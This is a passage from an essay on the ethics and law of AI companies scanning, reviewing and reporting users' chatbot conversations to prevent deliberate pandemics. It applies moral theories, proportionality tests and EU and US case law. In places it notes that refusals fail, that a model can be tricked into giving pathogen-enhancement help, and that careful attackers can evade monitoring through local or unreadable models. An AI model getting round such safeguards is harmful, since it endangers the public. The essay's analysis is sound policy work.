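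In a more damaging example from Alexander, the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold. Someone could then put one more person in danger, which would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save everyone else. Similarly, an AI company whose chatbot isn't dangerous enough to justify reading private conversations could release a more capable one, and the added danger would then justify the reading. A deontologist could reasonably insist that a company may not cite a risk it chose to create, at least if it could have withheld the model or removed the dangerous capability.

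That point also supports reading. Deontologists usually judge people more harshly for doing harm than for failing to prevent it, and a company whose chatbot explains how to enhance a pathogen is more than a bystander. The encyclopedia describes a view on which helping someone else do evil is less serious than doing it oneself, but the company still has more reason to check its own product than a post office has to open letters. Having the chatbot refuse to answer would be a less intrusive way to avoid contributing to harm, but refusals don't work reliably.

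Finally, the sliding-scale version may not be distinct from consequentialism. Alexander and Moore note that it may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which people give extra weight to wrongs they commit themselves. If so, the objection to reading would only give privacy much more weight, and a large enough reduction in risk could still outweigh it.

### Comparing complaints one person at a time

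Scanlon later developed a theory that avoids adding up people's losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To test a principle, he compared the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest any one person has against the alternatives. His best-known example is Jones, who is trapped in a television transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint close to Jones's.

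Applied after the event, this supports reading the conversations, though it might look like a defence of the individual user against the crowd. Someone dying in the pandemic could complain that the company let it happen to spare each user a small loss of privacy. No user has a complaint nearly as strong, and since small complaints don't add up, even one death would justify the reading, whether a million people or a billion would have lost some privacy.

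The comparison comes out differently if people make it before the event, when nobody knows who will die. If the pandemic kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, each person has a 1 in 800 chance of being among the victims. Reading lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic by 1 in 100,000, so it lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 80 million. In the United States, there is very roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so travelling one mile less by car each year would reduce a person's risk by about as much. Someone could reasonably prefer keeping their chats private to a reduction that small.

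Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the before-the-event approach, which philosophers call ex ante contractualism. Its appeal is clearest in cases like vaccination. Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a permanent limp but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. After the event, the vaccine looks wrong, because the dead child has a stronger complaint than a child left with a limp would have. Yet every parent would choose the vaccine beforehand, because it gives each child much better prospects.

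The size of the catastrophe still matters on this approach, because a higher death toll raises each person's risk. If reading conversations cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that killed a billion people by 1 in 1,000, each person's yearly risk of death would fall by about 1 in 8,000, which is close to an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. It would be hard to refuse that much safety to keep conversations private.

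One death is more or less certain in a million vaccinations, but in nearly every year nobody's life depends on reading conversations, and once in a very long while 10 million lives do. A contractualist who compares complaints after the event could therefore discount the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victims whom reading would have saved. The table gives the results in dollars, as in the earlier example, at $10 million a life. Scanlon wouldn't use money, but it makes it easier to see how far apart the methods are.

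| How to measure the complaint of a person whom reading might save | Its size | One user's privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| After the event, with no discount | $10 million | $1 |
| After the event, discounted by 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $1 |
| Before the event | about 12 cents | $1 |

Critics say the before-the-event approach permits too much. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that its implications are very hard for contractualists to accept. In a standard example of this sort of problem, a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, each person is five times as likely to be one of the five as to be the one killed. A policy of killing for organs would therefore improve everybody's prospects, so nobody would have a strong complaint in advance.

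A similar worry applies to people whom a company wrongly reports to the police. Before anyone is reported, each user's chance of being wrongly reported is tiny, so each has only a tiny complaint against the policy. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why anyone owes compensation to people harmed by a useful but risky practice. A company that adopted Frick's approach would need some other reason to apologise to the student whose door the police broke down.

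Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk and ignoring the part of the risk that comes only from people's ignorance. If someone is already planning an attack that will succeed unless a reviewer opens the right conversation, the low probability in the example partly reflects what the company doesn't know. The victims' complaints should then be discounted much less. But chance would still affect whether the laboratory work succeeded and whom the disease reached, and nobody can say how to divide the 1 in 100,000 between luck and ignorance.

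So a theory built to protect individuals doesn't always forbid reading. Depending on when people make the comparison, it can imply that reading is required to save a single life or that it is wrong because the risks outweigh the benefits for everyone. Frick's version seems the better guide to a permanent policy that covers everybody, but it doesn't give the few people who suffer most from false suspicion the protection they need.

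### Does a scan count if nobody looks?

If only human review takes away privacy, Frick's comparison favors review instead of opposing it. Suppose, as before, that reviewers open the chats of one user in 100,000 and that each of those users loses $10,000 worth of privacy. Each user's expected loss is then 10 cents a year, slightly less than the 12 cents' worth of safety each gets in return. Users lose more than they gain only if the scan itself also takes away some of their privacy.

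Macnish (2018) argues in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* that people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. If she kept it shut, he lost control of the diary but no privacy. He also loses no privacy if she never opened it but pretends she did and demands £100,000 to keep quiet, though this leaves him worse off than if she had read it out of curiosity and told nobody.

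Macnish concludes that collecting people's information can harm them more than violating their privacy would. People who don't know whether someone has looked will behave as if someone has. They have also lost the power to decide what happens to the information. Macnish uses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's scheme, which sorts risky decisions by who bears the harm, who benefits and who decides. The owner of a diary normally does all three. Once a stranger has it, the owner bears the harm while the stranger decides and may benefit, an arrangement Macnish thinks is often the most troubling. With AI conversations, users bear the harm, the public gets most of the safety, and the company decides. The company isn't neutral either, because it will get the blame for an attack it missed and seldom hears from people who stopped confiding in its chatbot.

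Macnish assumed that whoever gets access is human. He left open whether a program's access counts, and said that if it does, automated searches of bulk data are a gross violation even on his own definition. One defense of these programs, close to Posner's remark about sentience, is that only someone who can understand information can intrude by obtaining it. On that view a keyword filter doesn't intrude, because it doesn't understand the messages it scans.

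That argument was easier to accept when scanners were keyword filters. OpenAI's second-tier scanner is a model that reasons about what is going on in a conversation. Whether or not it understands anything, it can infer what a user is up to and stop the chatbot from answering, which is much of what people fear from a human reader. Kerr points out in *Schrödinger's Robot* that machines have begun to outperform human experts at particular tasks, yet they count as "nothing" in privacy law.

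The campaigner Wendy Grossman argues in *Automate and chill* that storing and scanning intimate messages invades privacy even if no human sees them. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, supports the same conclusion on legal grounds. He would treat programs as agents that acquire knowledge on behalf of their owners, much as the law can treat a firm as knowing what its employees learn at work. A company could then no longer defend itself by saying that no human had read the messages.

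Chopra's proposal may prove too much when applied to a chatbot, which has to process every message to answer it. If the company knows whatever its software processes, it knew the whole conversation before any scanner ran, so the complaint about scanning would have to concern what the company does with that knowledge. Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy fits this complaint better than accounts based on control or access. She argues that people have a right to an appropriate flow of information, where the norms of each setting determine what is appropriate. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer. By the same reasoning, a user who gives a chatbot her medical history to get advice may object when the company uses it to decide whether she is dangerous, even if software makes the decision.

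Her objection would be weaker if the scan checked only for pathogen work, ignored everything else and kept no record. That scan would still be a use she didn't ask for, but a very slight one. The republican complaint would also be slight, provided the company really had no way to open the conversation later.

### Watching everyone or watching suspects

Hadjimatheou (2014), in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, argues that watching only those who have given some cause for suspicion is often worse than watching everybody, though many people think the opposite. Surveillance stigmatises people when it singles them out. A guard who pulls one man out of an airport queue humiliates him in front of the other passengers, whereas nobody is marked as a suspect by a scanner that every passenger walks through. Blanket checks also leave less room for prejudice, since nobody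 decides whom to check.

She rejects the reply that blanket surveillance abandons the presumption of innocence, because the police can intrude on people without suspecting them. When they tap a suspect's phone, they also hear his family without treating them as criminals. She thinks singling people out without good evidence does violate the presumption, and her example is a British anti-terrorism power that let police stop and search people on a hunch. By one count she cites, as few as 0.6% of those searches in 2008–09 led to an arrest.

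Hadjimatheou accepts that blanket surveillance intrudes on many more innocent people than targeted surveillance does. She judges how serious each intrusion is by whether people expect it and can plan for it, how sensitive the information is, how many others see it, and how long they keep it. Airport screening does well on most of these criteria. Passengers know it is coming and can leave embarrassing things out of their hand luggage. Chatbot users can also leave out embarrassing details, but those are often what they want help with.

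She concludes that blanket surveillance is easiest to justify when it enforces the rules of a particular activity, and hardest when it enforces the criminal law in general. Speed cameras watch all drivers because only drivers can speed. Using them to catch tax evaders would be harder to justify. Scanning for attempts to misuse a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens is fairly close to using a speed camera, since it checks for misuse of the service itself, but scanning for any sign that a user has broken any law is closer to the tax case, because people discuss every part of their lives with chatbots.

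Her argument covers only the first step of AI companies' systems. Once a scanner has picked out some users for review, the surveillance is targeted, and the people it picks are disproportionately biologists. That resembles profiling, which Hadjimatheou thinks carries the greatest risk of discrimination and produces many false positives. The stigma is smaller than at an airport, because a user who is cleared may never learn of the review. But a user who doesn't know about the review can't complain about it, which doesn't seem to improve the company's moral position.

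### Does accepting the terms amount to consent?

A person can waive a right, so consent would answer most of these objections. Nozick's side constraints protect people from what others do to them without their consent. If a company says clearly that it scans conversations and sometimes reads them, and an adult signs up anyway, a strict follower of Nozick has little to object to. They could still object strongly if a government ordered every company to read conversations, because users could no longer choose a company that doesn't.

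Accepting terms of service is weak consent, however. Few people read the terms, and the company can change them later. A single click also covers very different things. Someone who agrees that software may check for misuse hasn't obviously agreed that a contractor may read about her divorce, or that the company may send the conversation to the police. Asking about these separately would give her a fairer choice, but the company could hardly make the scan for catastrophic misuse optional, because an attacker would opt out.

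Hadjimatheou agrees with the sociologist Gary Marx that a choice is less voluntary when people lose a lot by opting out, but she adds that surveillance can be justifiable without truly voluntary consent. For most people, giving up chatbots would be easier than giving up email. It is harder for someone whose employer expects her to use one, and it will get harder as more services depend on them. The banks and hospitals that disliked Anthropic's 30-day storage rule had a real choice because they could hold out for better terms.

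A user's consent also waives only her own right, not the rights of other people whose information appears in her conversations. Users paste in emails from colleagues and describe their friends' illnesses, and an AI agent may work through messages from hundreds of people who have never heard of the company. This may be the most serious gap in the argument from consent, and better-written terms wouldn't close it because these people never consented.

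Some writers reject the view of privacy that the whole argument assumes. According to a review in The Nation (2025), the political theorist Lowry Pressly considers it a pernicious mistake to treat private information as a kind of property, so that the only issue is whether users or companies control it. Users can sign away property, but if privacy matters because people need some part of life that nobody is examining, their consent doesn't meet that need.

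### Services that no operator can read

Some engineers would settle the dispute by making reading impossible. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system that runs AI requests on its servers without letting even Apple's staff see them. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, has since built a chatbot called Confer with a similar aim. In these systems, the user's device encrypts each message so that only a sealed-off part of the server can unlock it. Before sending anything, the device checks that this part is running software that outsiders can inspect. The model answers there, and the answer comes back encrypted. People can get the same result more simply by running a downloadable model on their own computer.

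The republican account gives the best reason for building services whose operators can't read users' conversations. A company that only promises not to read them still has the power to do so, and a government can force it to break its promise. Building the service so that the company can't read them removes that power. Users also don't have to trust the company's reviewers or study its terms, and the friends they write about get the same protection.

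A service whose operator can't read conversations can still keep some safeguards. The model can refuse dangerous requests, and a classifier could run inside the sealed system and block answers without reporting them to anyone. But the operator gives up human review and referral, and it can't easily connect one person's requests across several accounts. It also loses the chance to learn from successful attacks. If someone tricks the model into explaining how to enhance a pathogen, the operator may not find out until someone publishes the method or uses it. OpenAI's scheme for business customers keeps some of this oversight, because alerts still reach the company, but it depends on a customer who can investigate them.

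Giving up these tools means accepting a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe. Defenders of unreadable services can reply that people already accept a similar risk with encrypted messaging, which terrorists use too. That reply is only partly right, because a chatbot can teach its users something new, which an encrypted messenger can't do by itself. Unreadable services can also make everyone else's loss of privacy less useful. If one of them offers a model as capable as the rest, a careful attacker will use it, and the companies that read conversations will mostly be reading those of people who had no reason to hide.

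## The case that limited reading is permissible if it is proportionate

Many people think that a large enough danger can justify some loss of privacy, but they don't trust a single calculation to settle how much. The proportionality test breaks the decision into steps. German courts developed it, and courts in Canada, South Africa and most of Europe now use versions of it to decide when a state may limit a right. A judge first asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, then whether it is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim, and then whether it is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work about as well. If the measure passes all three steps, the judge compares the good it does with the harm it does to people's rights.

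The order of the steps in the proportionality test matters because the size of the feared harm counts mainly in the last one. The prospect of 10 million deaths can outweigh a great deal of privacy, but it can't justify a scanner that never catches anyone, or one that a better lock on the laboratory freezer would make unnecessary.

Someone weighing expected value would reject a scanner that catches no one, as would a judge applying a proportionality test. The two approaches differ when nobody knows whether reading works. Sunstein thought that not knowing the odds was no excuse for doing nothing. Under a proportionality test, the side that wants to intrude has to produce the evidence, and a judge who gets none should rule against it. The approaches also differ if a company could get the same protection by spending $50 million more on safer models. Someone weighing expected value would compare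 the $50 million with the privacy it saved, while a judge would usually expect the company to pay unless the cost was unreasonable.

### Applying the test to pathogen misuse

Preventing a deliberate pandemic is a legitimate aim. A company may also want to avoid lawsuits or catch fraud, but each of those aims needs its own justification. For example, a company can't use the risk of a smallpox attack to justify reading a conversation about tax evasion.

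The suitability test is fairly easy to meet. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a law that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. Opponents pointed out that criminals could use anonymous services. The judges replied that this limited the law's usefulness but didn't make it unsuitable. By the same reasoning, scanning can be suitable even though a careful attacker could avoid it by using a downloadable model, as long as some attackers are not careful.

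Human review is suitable only if reviewers can judge what they read. Automated flags can be badly wrong. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The suit accuses him of stalking and threatening his ex-girlfriend. A sensible person could correct that mistake in minutes, but it takes a trained biologist to tell vaccine research from weapons work. A reviewer without that training may do little better than the software.

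Referring users to law enforcement can help against some threats. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user who repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. Local police identified her, found that he had been sending her anonymous messages, and arrested him. He pleaded guilty and got eight years' probation. The police had a victim to warn and messages to check, whereas a tip about pathogen enhancement might give them only a stranger's technical questions, without a specific victim or date.

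The less intrusive means include refusals by the model, vetted access for biologists and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. None of them is perfect, so reading may still be necessary, but its benefit is limited to stopping attacks that they miss. Suppose that without any of these measures the chance of the 10-million-death pandemic would be 1 in 1,000 a year, and that together they stop nine attacks in ten. Reading that caught half of the rest would cut the yearly chance by 1 in 20,000. That is enough to break even if the loss of privacy costs each user $1 a year, but far from enough if it costs $100.

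A judge would also ask whether each kind of reading is necessary once the milder kinds are in place. If an automatic block ends the danger, no one needs to open the conversation. Human review is easier to defend when the same person keeps returning with new disguises, because another block may not stop them. The judge would have to compare referral with closing the account, which is milder but leaves the person free to go elsewhere.

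In the earlier example, the benefit of opening 10,000 people's chats a year equalled the harm if doing so lowered the yearly chance of the pandemic by 1 in a million. Here that reduction has to come on top of whatever scanning achieves alone. If a wrongful police visit does $1 million of harm, a hundred of them a year do as much harm as all 10,000 reviews. The proportionate policy is therefore probably a good deal of scanning, much less review and very few referrals, with each step requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

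It is hard to settle how strong the evidence for a referral should be. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort describes OpenAI's handling of the account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting. About a dozen employees reviewed the flagged posts and, after some debate, decided that the posts showed no credible and imminent threat. Van Dort proposes a tipline, where outside experts would decide which reports should go to the police. This might suit biology cases well, since few police officers can assess a laboratory protocol. But it would send more people's conversations to another group of strangers, and a judge would have to count that as an intrusion too.

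### How European courts let the stakes count

*Digital Rights Ireland* shows how far a serious aim can justify a law. The directive at issue covered records of who contacted whom, when, from where and by what means, but not what they said. Governments wanted the records to investigate serious crime, including terrorism. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the directive.

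The judges held that storing the records was itself an intrusion, even if the information was not sensitive and no one had been inconvenienced. Access by the authorities was a further intrusion. So in European law, Macnish's unopened diary does involve a loss of privacy. The judges accepted that fighting terrorism was of the utmost importance, but said this did not by itself make the storage necessary. They struck down the directive because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

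European Union law also has something close to a side constraint. The Charter of Fundamental Rights lets governments limit a right only if they respect its "essence", and they cannot justify a breach of that essence by weighing it against other interests. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court found that the directive respected the essence of privacy because it gave no one knowledge of the content of communications. The following year, the court decided a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner who objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States. *Making the Essence of Fundamental Rights Real*, a commentary on the judgment, reports that the court said a law giving public authorities "access on a generalised basis to the content of electronic communications" compromises the essence of the right to privacy.

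A law that let officials browse everybody's chats would therefore fail before a judge weighed the risk of a pandemic. The outcome is less clear for a law that required companies to scan every chat with software and hand over only the flagged ones. The authorities would learn the content of very few conversations, but a program run on their orders would have scanned all of them. The answer may depend on whether a program can have "knowledge" of what it processes, the question Chopra raised.

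For records that don't include content, EU law explicitly allows more surveillance when the stakes are higher. In October 2020 the Court of Justice decided several cases about British, French and Belgian surveillance laws, including *La Quadrature du Net*, which it summarised in *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). To fight serious crime, a government may order companies to keep traffic and location data only for specific targets, such as certain groups of people or places. If it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", it may order them to keep everyone's data, and may also have software analyse it.

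An engineered pandemic would surely count as a threat to national security, but the court designed this exception for emergencies. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, although the government can extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must also be able to check that the threat is real. An attack with a steady 1 in 1,000 chance each year is foreseeable in one sense, but the risk doesn't begin or end. If that risk qualified, the government could keep renewing the order, and the emergency exception would become permanent.

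The European Court of Human Rights, a separate body that hears complaints against 46 countries under the European Convention on Human Rights, has been more willing to accept bulk surveillance of content. In 2021 it ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* on the interception programmes that Edward Snowden had revealed. It held that a state may intercept communications in bulk to look for unknown threats, provided safeguards apply throughout. The court divided the process into stages: initial collection, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and use or sharing of the results. It said the intrusion grows more serious at each stage. An AI company's monitoring of conversations follows a similar sequence.

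Britain lost because its safeguards were weak. A government minister had approved the warrants, but someone independent of the government should have. The warrant applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. An AI company that had to meet these standards would need an outsider to approve what its scanner looks for. Anthropic's unalterable log of staff access would help with later checks, but approval inside the company would not be independent.

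The same court set a firmer limit in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law made the messaging service Telegram store the content of all messages for six months, give the security services access and help them decrypt messages. Russia argued that terrorists had used Telegram's encrypted "secret chats" to coordinate an attack in St Petersburg. The judges accepted that protecting national security was a legitimate aim. But Telegram apparently couldn't decrypt the suspects' chats without weakening encryption for all its users, and the judges found that disproportionate. They also held that general access to content without sufficient safeguards impaired the very essence of the right to private life. According to a summary in IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law, the judgment matters for every country in the convention, not only Russia.

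*Podchasov* would make it hard for a European government to ban chatbots like Confer, whose operator can't read the conversations. The government could argue that a chatbot, unlike Telegram, can teach its users something new, a difference the judges had no reason to consider.

### Reading by companies and reading by order of the state

All these judgments concern what governments may do or order companies to do. Neither the charter nor the convention directly governs a company that decides for itself to scan its users' chats, but data-protection law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" must show that using the data is necessary for those interests and that the user's interests don't override them. This is a small proportionality test, which the company initially applies to itself.

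Van Dort notes that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires large online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. The United States has no such general duty. An exception in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets companies give conversations to the police in an emergency, but only if the company believes in good faith that the danger "requires disclosure without delay". That standard, like OpenAI's own test of imminence, is hard to meet when someone is still months away from a working pathogen.

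The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restrains only the government. If a company searches its own servers for its own reasons and passes on what it finds, that doesn't count as a government search, under what lawyers call the private search doctrine. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), the Institute for Law & AI's commentary on misuse, explains how the doctrine applies to child abuse images. American law requires companies to report the images they find but doesn't require them to look for them. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court upheld this arrangement, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

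A government could use the same arrangement for pathogen misuse, requiring companies to report it but letting them decide whether to scan for it. De Mello Barreto notes that a company might then stop scanning to avoid having anything to report. If the government responded by pressing companies to scan, those scans could count as government searches. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, including tests that the rules authorised but did not require, because the government had made clear that it strongly preferred testing. Whether a voluntary safety programme counts as a government search may therefore depend on what officials said to the company in private meetings.

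Whether a company employee has read a conversation can also affect what the police may do without a warrant. Under the private search doctrine, they may generally repeat what a private party did but may not go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and an investigator opened them without a warrant. The appeals court held that he needed one because no Google employee had opened the attachments, so he saw more than Google had. Some other appeals courts have been more lenient. Where *Wilson* applies, a user whose conversation is read by the company's staff loses some privacy from them and may also lose some constitutional protection from the police.

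The legal distinction between companies and states makes moral sense up to a point. A state can imprison people, and its citizens can't switch to a competitor. But a stranger reading about someone's divorce is much the same intrusion whether the stranger works for a company or a state. The present rules are stricter when a legislature has openly ordered the reading than when a company's safety team has decided on it. Someone who thinks proportionality is a moral requirement as well as a legal one would want the company to meet it too.

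### What American users can expect to keep from the government

American judges ask whether the government carried out a search and, if it did, whether the search was reasonable, which usually requires a warrant based on probable cause. They don't use the four-step test. For a long time, courts held that the government did not carry out a search when it obtained information a person had given to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the phone numbers a person dials. Taken literally, this third-party doctrine would leave every word typed into a chatbot unprotected.

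Courts have narrowed the rule that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they share with a company. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to get the content of emails from the company that stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of where a mobile phone had been, which the phone company collects automatically. The Court reasoned that these records reveal far more than bank records do, and that people don't share them in any ordinary sense, because they can hardly live without a phone.

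The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google's location data for phones near the scene. The government argued that users had given up their privacy by choosing to turn on Google's location service. The majority replied that people don't share private information with a company, in the relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared the location record to a personal journal, and to the emails and photographs that people regard as their own wherever a company stores them. The justices held that the police had carried out a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

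*Chatrie* doesn't mention AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that lawyers should combine it with *Warshak*, because *Warshak* protects content and *Chatrie* defeats the claim that users waive protection by using the service. Chat logs are more like journals than most first-person records are, so their argument seems likely to succeed. But the judges in *Warshak* also said that a provider's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails might be enough to defeat their expectation of privacy. If courts applied that to chatbots, a company that disclosed its scanning to users would weaken their protection against the government. *Chatrie* gives courts some reason not to, since the justices refused to treat a user's acceptance of a company's data collection as consent to police access.

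In May 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. Most existing rulings concern other questions. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that lawyer-client privilege didn't protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. According to Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness*, the judge found that the defendant couldn't reasonably expect privacy, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy said the company might share users' data with government authorities. But people lose lawyer-client privilege much more easily than their protection against searches.

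In June 2026 another federal judge in New York refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. The same month, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reported that a state judge had protected a user's chats from the other side in a private lawsuit because they were part of the user's preparation for the case. These disputes all began with a known person and a known case, whereas scanning begins with every user.

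The nearest thing to a search of all users is a warrant that federal agents obtained in September 2025. They were investigating child exploitation and didn't know who their suspect was, but he had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had asked that question. OpenAI would have had to search many people's conversations to find him, but the agents already had evidence that he had committed a crime, which someone scanning for a future attacker doesn't have.

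A government that wants chats from a company usually gets a warrant. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act already requires one for both the user's prompts and the model's replies, and notes that OpenAI requires one under its policy. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the Constitution requires one too.

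### Bank records as a model

Lawyers for a state that wanted to make AI companies keep records would probably start with the precedent for banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report large ones. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), and de Mello Barreto attributes this to three features of the law: the government needed legal process to get the records, the requirements covered particular kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to fighting crime.

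He doubts that these would be enough for chatbots, citing *Carpenter*. Courts applying that case consider how revealing the information is, how much of it there is and how many people it covers, and whether people can avoid handing it over. The first two factors favor protecting chats, because chats expose intimate thoughts directly and hundreds of millions of people use the services. He thinks the third is the weakest ground for protection, because users consciously type each question, though this could change as AI becomes part of ordinary office software. He concludes that blanket monitoring might be constitutionally suspect, while a narrower scheme with strong safeguards could be upheld.

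Since he wrote in March 2025, *Chatrie* has strengthened the part of the argument he thought weakest. The majority observed that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and refused to make protection depend on how many people use a particular feature. It would be odd to protect a location log because people can't sensibly avoid smartphones, but leave chats unprotected because people choose what to type, as they also do in emails.

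### Searches of people nobody suspects

American law comes closest to an exception for catastrophes in cases about physical searches. In 1998 the police in Indianapolis set up roadblocks to look for drugs. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court held the roadblocks unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, and the police can't stop people for that without suspecting them of something. But the majority added that the Constitution would almost certainly permit "an appropriately tailored roadblock set up to thwart an imminent terrorist attack".

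That remark wasn't part of the decision, and an imminent attack is a much more specific danger than the chance that someone is misusing a chatbot. A federal appeals court went further in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006). After the London bombings of July 2005, the New York police began searching subway riders' bags at checkpoints. They chose riders by a fixed rule, such as every tenth person, and anyone who didn't want a search could leave the station. The court upheld the programme without requiring evidence of a specific plot against the subway or statistics on how well the searches worked. It accepted experts' testimony that unpredictable searches deter terrorists, who want their plans to go smoothly.

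Supporters of scanning can point to *MacWade*, the precedent most favourable to searching everyone to prevent a catastrophe. The threat was rare and deadly, the police treated all riders alike, and each search was brief. But riders knew about the search and could refuse it, and officers could look only for explosives. The rules also barred officers from trying to read any written material they found in a bag, which was part of the reason the court allowed the searches.

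A scan that reported only attempts at pathogen misuse might have another defence. The Supreme Court has held that having a trained dog sniff the outside of a car for drugs isn't a search, because the sniff reveals only whether illegal drugs are present, and no one has a right to keep those secret. The same reasoning might apply to a perfect scanner, but real scanners also flag vaccine researchers and worried parents, and it isn't illegal to ask about a virus.

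The justices in *Chatrie* also kept the usual rule that the police can act without a warrant when an emergency leaves no time to get one. If the FBI learned that someone was about to release a pathogen and had used a particular chatbot to prepare it, few judges would make the agents wait. The harder case is permanent scanning with no particular suspect. If a government ordered it, *Edmond* suggests that its purpose would matter a great deal. A programme confined to mass-casualty weapons would have a decent chance in court, but it would probably fail if it also looked for drug dealing or tax fraud.

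### What goes into the balance

Even people who accept the test disagree about what the judge should weigh at the end. In a 2020 article on surveillance and proportionality, Kira Vrist Rønn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen addressed this question using a distinction from Jeff McMahan's work on the ethics of war. Narrow proportionality applies to harm done to people who have made themselves liable to it, such as an attacking soldier. Wide proportionality applies to harm done to people who haven't, such as civilians living near a military target. Harming them requires a stronger justification, namely that the alternative would be much worse.

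Someone who is enhancing a pathogen in order to kill people has little grounds for complaint if a reviewer reads his chats, so narrow proportionality is easy to satisfy. But nearly all the intrusion falls on other people. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen apply wide proportionality to "collateral intrusion", as when police tapping a suspect's phone also hear his family. Scanning a billion users fits this category less well, because a company looking for an unknown attacker examines each innocent conversation on purpose. It can find the guilty one only by checking the others. The police overhear the family as a side effect of listening to the suspect, and would skip those calls if they could. Many moral philosophers think that using innocent people as a means needs more justification than harming them as a side effect. But the harm to most users is tiny, and airport baggage screening also examines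 innocent people on purpose.

In a 2003 article on security and liberty after the September 11 attacks, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the image of a balance between the two. If people picture them as weights on a pair of scales, any increase in danger seems to call for a cut in liberty, whether or not the cut would make anyone safer. He wanted defenders of new powers to show that the powers would work, since a frightened public may want its government to do something even if it does no good. He also asked who was losing liberty and who was gaining security, because the people who lose most are often a minority. And he pointed out that giving the state more power makes people less secure against the state itself, which should be weighed against any gain in safety.

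His worry is most serious when the feared harm is vast. Almost any intrusion looks small next to a loss of $100 trillion, so the balance will nearly always favour reading. The protection has to come from the earlier steps, where the government must show that reading works and that milder measures wouldn't be enough. But judges tend to defer on those points to security officials, who say they know things they can't reveal in court. The judges in *MacWade* accepted expert opinion in place of figures, and those in *Digital Rights Ireland* found the measure suitable because the records gave investigators "additional opportunities" to solve crimes.

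A defender of proportionate reading can answer that judges don't have to be so lenient. They could require a company or government to let independent experts test its scanner in secret, and to stop scanning if the tests went badly. An outside body could publish how many people's chats reviewers opened, how many of those people were innocent, and how many the company reported to the police, without revealing what the scanner looks for. These measures would meet Waldron's demand for evidence and partly answer his question about who bears the harm. They wouldn't remove the new power, and a government that depended on the scanner would have a strong reason to keep it running after a bad result.

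## Whether a small probability of vast harm should decide the matter

The worked examples so far use a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a deliberate pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, reading conversations would have to stop every such attack to make up for $1 of lost privacy per user. If it is lower still, reading couldn't make up for that loss even by stopping every attack. The true chance isn't known, but forecasters, laboratory researchers and the AI companies have gathered evidence about it.

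### What forecasters expect

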